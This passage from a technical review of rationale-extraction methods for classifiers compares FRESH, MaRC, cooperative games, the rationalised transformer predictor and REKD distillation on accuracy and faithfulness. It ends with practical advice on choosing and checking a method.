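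The protection would probably be weaker with text. Ellinson and colleagues point out that a predictor could still detect the replacements if it learned which values occur together in real data. BERT has already learned this for words, since its pretraining consists largely of predicting missing words. It could easily detect that random words around "wet cardboard" don't belong there. The theoretical remedy is to draw replacements that fit the selected words. A language model could supply them, but every training step would then require more computation.

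### Explaining a decision without making it

The objection to MaRC and the rationalised transformer predictor is that their labels depend on the whole text, so the rationale may not show what the classifier used. With FRESH or N2R, a word outside the rationale can't influence the final predictor directly. *Breaking Free from MMI* treats this as the main advantage of such systems, and warns that an explanation produced separately from a prediction can look plausible without reflecting that prediction.

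Brinner and Zarrieß reply that their rationales explain the decision rather than determine it. Their classifier never depends on the mask for its label, so the mask can't control the classifier the way a dominant selector controls a predictor.

The rationalised transformer predictor deals well with Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a selector that responds to "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the classifier. Leaving "Iran" in the complement would keep the probability of a negative label high, so the loss would push the mask to include the word. The user would then have a chance of noticing the bias.

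But the loss only encourages a faithful mask and doesn't guarantee one. It measures how the classifier responds to texts blended with filler. Training on labels never included such texts, and the classifier may respond to them differently than to the original review. The preference for smooth passages can also make the mask include words that the classifier ignores. Brinner and Zarrieß acknowledge that scores for words can't fully describe how a model reaches its decision.

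Good faithfulness scores are also weaker evidence when a method works much like the scores. Brinner and Zarrieß discount the high scores of Shapley values because that method adds words and measures the change in the output, much as the scores do. The same caution applies to their own methods, which optimise the mask for nearly the same quantities. *Enjoy the Salience* uses a related measure, the share of words that must be removed, most important first, before the label changes. This share is easier to interpret than an average probability, but it also relies on texts with words missing.

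Edited reviews would provide a more independent check. If "Smells of wet cardboard" explains the label, changing it to "Smells of fresh citrus" should reverse the prediction, while changing "Pours a clear gold" to "Pours a deep brown" should make no difference. The text still reads naturally after either edit, so the classifier's response is easier to trust.

Someone who needs certainty about which words the label depends on can train another predictor on only the words the masks select, since FRESH accepts scores from any source. That certainty applies only to the new predictor, and the original classifier may still rely on "gold". MaRC takes two and a half minutes per text, so masks for 1,600 training reviews would take almost three days. The rationalised transformer predictor needs only one pass per review.

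## What a short rationale costs in accuracy, and which method to choose

A system that gives rationales often classifies worse than an ordinary classifier with the same encoder. Shortening the rationale can lower accuracy only when the predictor sees nothing else. In FRESH or a cooperative game, cutting a rationale from thirty words to ten takes twenty words away from the predictor. In the rationalised transformer predictor, the classifier reads the whole review either way, so the same cut does not change the predicted labels.

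Anyone building a classifier therefore has to decide whether its label must depend only on the selected words, and how much accuracy they would give up for that guarantee. The length of the rationale affects accuracy only if the label must depend on those words alone.

### Accuracy and length

Dai and Goebel measured the accuracy lost by using short rationales on IMDB film reviews. They trained selectors and predictors together, aiming to select about 10% of the tokens. They used three sizes of BERT and compared each pair with a full-text classifier of the same size. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, with standard deviations. The distilled systems also learned from a larger system's rationales.

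| Encoder | Full text | About 10% of tokens | About 10%, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 0.914 ± 0.004 | 0.912 ± 0.004 | – |
| BERT Small | 0.889 ± 0.003 | 0.881 ± 0.005 | 0.906 ± 0.002 |
| BERT Mini | 0.877 ± 0.003 | 0.863 ± 0.005 | 0.892 ± 0.002 |

For BERT Base, the 0.002 loss in accuracy amounts to 50 of the 25,000 test reviews and could easily be due to chance, given how much the runs vary. The losses of 0.008 and 0.014 for the smaller encoders are at least four times their standard errors, so they are probably real.

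Film reviews are an easy case, because reviewers often repeat their verdict and a few strong words can be enough to tell a positive review from a negative one. Dai and Goebel found much larger losses in accuracy on images. They divided each image into 196 patches and trained selectors to keep about 15% of them, on CIFAR 10 (ten classes) and CIFAR 100 (grouped into twenty classes). They used vision transformers of three sizes as encoders.

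| Encoder | 10 classes: full image | 15% | 15%, distilled | 20 classes: full image | 15% | 15%, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.984 | 0.964 | – | 0.947 | 0.830 | – |
| Small | 0.981 | 0.889 | 0.968 | 0.944 | 0.779 | 0.845 |
| Tiny | 0.968 | 0.797 | 0.936 | 0.903 | 0.645 | 0.777 |

Harder tasks lose more accuracy partly because the rationale has to carry more information. A balanced two-way label needs one bit, while a choice among twenty equally common classes needs 4.3 bits. A patch that rules out most of the classes may still leave several. Training is also harder because a predictor that is often wrong gives the selector poor guidance. Dai and Goebel expected this to hurt weak encoders most, and the Tiny encoder did lose the most on both image tasks.

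The distilled results help to separate these two causes. With ten classes, the Small encoder needed about 45% of the image to reach an accuracy of 0.966 without distillation, but only 15% to reach 0.968 with it. The Tiny encoder shows the same pattern, with accuracies of 0.935 from 45% and 0.936 from 15%. The shorter selections could therefore hold enough information, but the small selectors had failed to find them without distillation. Most of the accuracy loss that had seemed to come from using short rationales was due to poor training.

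With twenty classes, distillation recovered only 40% of the accuracy the Small encoder lost and 51% of what the Tiny encoder lost. The rest may be unavoidable when so little of the image is kept. But the larger system the encoders were distilled from was only 84.8% accurate, which may also have limited what they could learn.

Nobody has published an equally careful test of length on beer reviews. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the standard system's accuracy on appearance was 79.7% with about 10% of the words, 86.3% with 20% and 84.3% with 30%. On palate, it was 84.7%, 82.6% and 87.1% at the same lengths. Extra words should not make a well-trained predictor worse, so these ups and downs probably arise because each figure comes from a single random seed. Measuring how length affects accuracy requires training several systems at each length.

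### Learning from a larger system's rationales

Dai and Goebel call their distillation method REKD, for rationale extraction with knowledge distillation. A large selector and predictor, the teacher, are trained first. A smaller pair, the student, then learns from the same texts as follows:

1. The teacher's and the student's selectors each compute a soft probability of keeping every word, using the Gumbel-Softmax formula.
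2. The program adds up the KL divergence between the two probabilities over all the words. This is the selection gap.
3. It computes the KL divergence between the label probabilities of the two predictors. This is the label gap.
4. The student lowers both gaps together with its own loss, which consists of the usual prediction loss and length penalty.

The full loss is

α × own loss + (1 − α) × (λ × selection gap + τ² × label gap),

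where τ is the temperature. Dai and Goebel used α = 0.3 and λ = 0.5. The factor τ² is there because a high temperature shrinks the gradient of the label gap.

Suppose the teacher keeps "cardboard" with a probability of 0.9 and "The" with a probability of 0.05, while the student gives both words 0.4. The selection gap is 0.55 nats for "cardboard" and 0.33 for "The". Training therefore raises the student's probability for "cardboard" and lowers it for "The", so the student can learn which words to select even if its predictor can't yet tell which word matters.

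The temperature falls during training, which moves the teacher's targets closer to 0 or 1. If the teacher's score for keeping a word is 2 higher than its score for dropping it, the target, ignoring random noise, is about 0.60 at a temperature of 5 and practically 1 at a temperature of 0.1.

Dai and Goebel removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered, using the ten-class images:

| What the student learns from | Small | Tiny |
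|---|---|---|
| Its own loss only | 0.889 | 0.797 |
| Its own loss and an earlier system of the same size | 0.911 | 0.820 |
| Its own loss and the teacher's labels | 0.702 | 0.650 |
| Its own loss and the teacher's rationales | 0.967 | 0.930 |
| The teacher's labels and rationales only | 0.967 | 0.928 |
| All three | 0.968 | 0.936 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the teacher's rationales. The teacher's labels alone made the student much worse, perhaps because the teacher based them on patches that the student's selector had not picked. The student's own loss adds little once the student has the teacher's rationales and labels.

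On IMDB, the distilled students beat full-text classifiers of their own size, by 0.017 for BERT Small and 0.015 for BERT Mini. This doesn't show that a small model classifies better from less text, because the full-text classifiers had no teacher, used one network instead of two, and trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 35. A fair comparison would distil a full-text student from the same kind of teacher. The gains from distillation on IMDB, 0.025 and 0.029, are larger than the losses from selection, so the students probably learned something about classifying reviews as well as about choosing words.

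Dai and Goebel argue that copying a teacher keeps students from developing private codes. That is plausible for codes a student would develop on its own, but the student also learns any code the teacher already uses, such as signalling the label by which full stops it selects. Dai and Goebel's accuracy figures can't rule this out. A builder should test the teacher for leakage before training any students, because they would all learn the same code.

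### Accuracy and the guarantee

Brinner and Zarrieß compared systems that have the guarantee with systems that don't. The table shows their results on the movie-review collection and on scientific abstracts from invasion biology. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the probability of the correct label and are averaged over 19 rationale lengths, from 5% to 95% of the text. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better. Shapley values and MaRC explain the same plain full-text classifier, so they share its label score.

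| System | Film: label F1 | Film: sufficiency | Film: comprehensiveness | Abstracts: label F1 | Abstracts: sufficiency | Abstracts: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier with Shapley values | 0.965 | −0.029 | 0.827 | 0.776 | −0.012 | 0.587 |
| Plain classifier with MaRC | 0.965 | 0.036 | 0.478 | 0.776 | 0.040 | 0.459 |
| Two-player game | 0.930 | −0.024 | 0.210 | 0.753 | −0.052 | 0.367 |
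| Three-player game | 0.955 | 0.003 | 0.354 | 0.703 | 0.017 | 0.472 |
| A2R | 0.955 | 0.109 | 0.320 | 0.654 | 0.128 | 0.338 |
| Rationalised transformer predictor | 0.975 | −0.029 | 0.851 | 0.777 | 0.088 | 0.697 |

At face value, the guarantee lowers accuracy by one to three and a half points on film reviews and by two to twelve on the abstracts, and the rationales are also less faithful. The rationalised transformer predictor seems to lose nothing. Each of these conclusions needs checking.

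The film scores move in steps of 0.005, which suggests a test set of about 200 reviews, so a difference of 0.01 would be two reviews. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute their lead over the plain classifier to variation between training runs. The three-player game is four reviews behind the rationalised transformer predictor. Even if it failed on all the same reviews plus those four, two equally good systems that disagreed on four reviews would have all four favour the same system by chance one time in eight. The two-player game is seven reviews behind the plain classifier, which is better evidence of a real loss but still comes from a single reported result.

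The size of that loss also depends on how the game was built. Dai and Goebel trained a two-player game with BERT Base, again on film reviews, and it lost 0.002, whereas this one lost 0.035. They had 20,000 training reviews instead of fewer than 2,000, and used straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. With enough data and a good gradient estimate, a game can evidently provide the guarantee with almost no loss on an easy task.

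The abstracts are harder, and A2R's accuracy losses on them are probably too large to be due to chance, though Brinner and Zarrieß warn that results on this dataset vary a lot between runs. The games select one set of words for all of an abstract's hypotheses, which also lowers their agreement with human highlights. On a score where random rankings get 0.220, the two-player game reached 0.272 and the three-player game 0.287, compared with 0.445 for the rationalised transformer predictor, which has a mask for every class. On film reviews, where each text has one label, the two-player game came much closer, scoring 0.516 against the predictor's 0.567.

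### Are the faithfulness scores fair to the games?

Since a game's predictor never trains on full texts, its full-text probability may be too low, which would improve its sufficiency score and harm its comprehensiveness score. Subtracting one score from the other removes the problem:

comprehensiveness − sufficiency = p(rationale only) − p(complement).

The full-text probability cancels out, so the result measures how much more strongly the selected words support the label than the rest of the text does.

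| System | Film reviews | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalised transformer predictor | 0.880 | 0.609 |
| Plain classifier with Shapley values | 0.856 | 0.599 |
| Plain classifier with MaRC | 0.442 | 0.419 |
| Three-player game | 0.351 | 0.455 |
| Two-player game | 0.234 | 0.419 |
| Random ranking | 0.011 | −0.003 |

Random rankings score about zero, as expected, because keeping a random 30% of a text is the same as removing a random 70%. On film reviews, the games remain far behind, so the unfamiliar full text explains little of the gap. But on the abstracts, both games do at least as well as MaRC. The rationalised transformer predictor still scores highest there, though only slightly above Shapley values.

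A different bias is harder to remove. With two balanced classes, a predictor with no evidence should give each label a probability of 0.5, so removing a rationale that contains all the evidence should give a comprehensiveness of at most about 0.5. A score of 0.851 means that the correct label's probability fell to 0.149 or less on average, so the classifier switched to the opposite label instead of becoming undecided.

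This can happen because the rationalised transformer predictor has a separate mask for each label. In a negative review with some praise for the cast, the mask for "negative" ranks the praise last, so the praise remains when the program removes everything else. The selector in a three-player game is trained to leave a complement from which nobody can infer the label, and even a perfect one would score only about 0.5. Part of the gap between 0.851 and 0.354 therefore reflects the systems' different objectives rather than how well they meet them.

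The average over 19 lengths adds to this. A builder who plans to show readers 10% of a review has little use for the score when 80% is removed, yet the average weights both lengths equally. Scores at the length readers will see would be more useful.

Brinner and Zarrieß attribute their method's weaker sufficiency on the abstracts (0.088) to its tendency to select long passages. A method that gives high scores to a few telling words scattered through the text can do better, because the classifier can easily predict the label from those words. But MaRC also tends to select passages and scored better, at 0.040, so this can't be the whole explanation.

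They also add four scores together to measure overall performance. On film reviews, their system totals 1.549 and the two-player game 0.796. Comprehensiveness accounts for 85% of that lead, so the lead mostly reflects a score with the biases just described.

As baselines, Brinner and Zarrieß wrote their own versions of the two-player and three-player games, since the originals did not use transformers, and took A2R from a later BERT version by Storek and his co-authors. Brinner and Zarrieß do not report how long they tuned each system or how much the results varied across random seeds. Earlier researchers also found that these games collapse most readily with BERT as the encoder. The comparison is therefore good evidence against putting a game on top of BERT without further precautions, but weaker evidence against games in general.

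After each pass through the training data, the models were scored on validation texts, and the best version was kept, judged partly by how well its rationales matched human highlights. A version that matches the highlights well may not be the best classifier, so this selection could have lowered some of the label scores. Anyone without human highlights also can't repeat the procedure.

### Choosing a method

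Before choosing a method, a builder should train a full-text classifier with the intended encoder, using about five seeds, and decide how much accuracy they are willing to lose by using a rationale. Without that baseline, they can't tell whether low accuracy comes from the rationale or from the difficulty of the task. The choice then depends on four facts about the project. The thresholds below are rules of thumb, not results from the literature.

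The guarantee is required if someone must be able to state which words the predictor used, for example because people can contest its decisions. In that case, FRESH is the simplest place to start, because its selector and predictor can't interlock and the builder sets the length directly. If its extracts reduce accuracy too much, the builder can next try a cooperative game with the A2I attacker. In both cases, the builder should check for leakage by training a separate classifier on randomly masked reviews, including very short ones. If the system's own predictor is right 90% of the time on the rationales and this classifier only 60%, the builder should stop, because the selections probably signal the label.

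If the guarantee is not required, the choice depends on whether the classifier already exists. For a new classifier, the rationalised transformer predictor gives a label and readable passages in one pass. For one already in use, Shapley values scored better on faithfulness than MaRC, but they pick scattered words. On film reviews, their overlap with whole human passages was 0.020, compared with 0.118 for MaRC. Both methods need hundreds of passes per text. A rationale can be checked by editing the review by hand. If changes outside the rationale reverse the label about as often as changes inside it, the rationale doesn't explain the decision and shouldn't be shown to users.

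If human highlights exist, a few hundred highlighted texts, with both labels well represented, are enough to catch gross failures. They also make it practical to tune a game, provided that the builder chooses settings on one half and reports scores on the other. Competing systems must select the same share of words, at the length the builder intends to use, because their ranking can change with length. On the decorrelated aroma reviews, Zhao and colleagues report an F1 of 77.2 for DR and 73.4 for FR at about 15% of the words, but 62.7 for DR and 68.2 for FR at about 11%.

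A rationale F1 no better than random selection should stop the project, however good the accuracy. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, using hotel reviews and BERT-Tiny, a variant labelled "OOD" (out-of-distribution) raised accuracy on cleanliness from 89.5% to 97.0%, while F1 fell from 19.1 to 8.3. Picking 10% of the words at random would give an F1 of about 9.4.

Without highlights, FRESH with a fixed length is the safer choice because fewer of its settings depend on them. The builder can still read fifty rationales for each label and run the leakage test. If the same punctuation marks or function words keep appearing in the rationales, more tuning for accuracy won't help, and the selector needs replacing.

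**How large is the encoder?** With small recurrent networks, FR and DR are well-tested remedies for interlocking, and PoRat can improve DR slightly. With a BERT-sized encoder, PLMR is a better choice if the guarantee is required, and the rationalised transformer predictor is better if it isn't. If the system must run on a phone or other weak hardware, the builder can train a large teacher and distil its rationales into a small student. Prompting a small language model is not a substitute. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 (2024) was 91.3% accurate on hotel service, but its rationales had an F1 of 10.0, roughly chance level.

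The way to check a method with any encoder is to train with at least five seeds and compare the rationale length, accuracy and selected text of every run, not just the averages. If one run in five selects nothing, everything or mostly punctuation, the method isn't ready for use, because the next retraining could fail in the same way. Keeping only the best run would hide the problem until that retraining.

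If ratings for other aspects predict the target label well, a builder who has those ratings can start by training on a decorrelated subset. A builder without them can use the remaining-discrepancy criterion, which had the best results among the methods designed for this problem, but the guarantee applies only after a new predictor is trained on its selections. Invariant rationalisation is worth trying only if the data fall into natural groups and the misleading clue is stronger in some groups than in others. None of these methods is suitable for auditing an existing classifier.

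To check the result, the builder can replace praise for a beer's appearance with criticism and leave the comments on its aroma unchanged. If the predicted aroma label changes in more than a few per cent of reviews, the system still depends on appearance, whatever its rationales contain. The next step is to collect or select better training reviews and repeat the test before adjusting the selector again.
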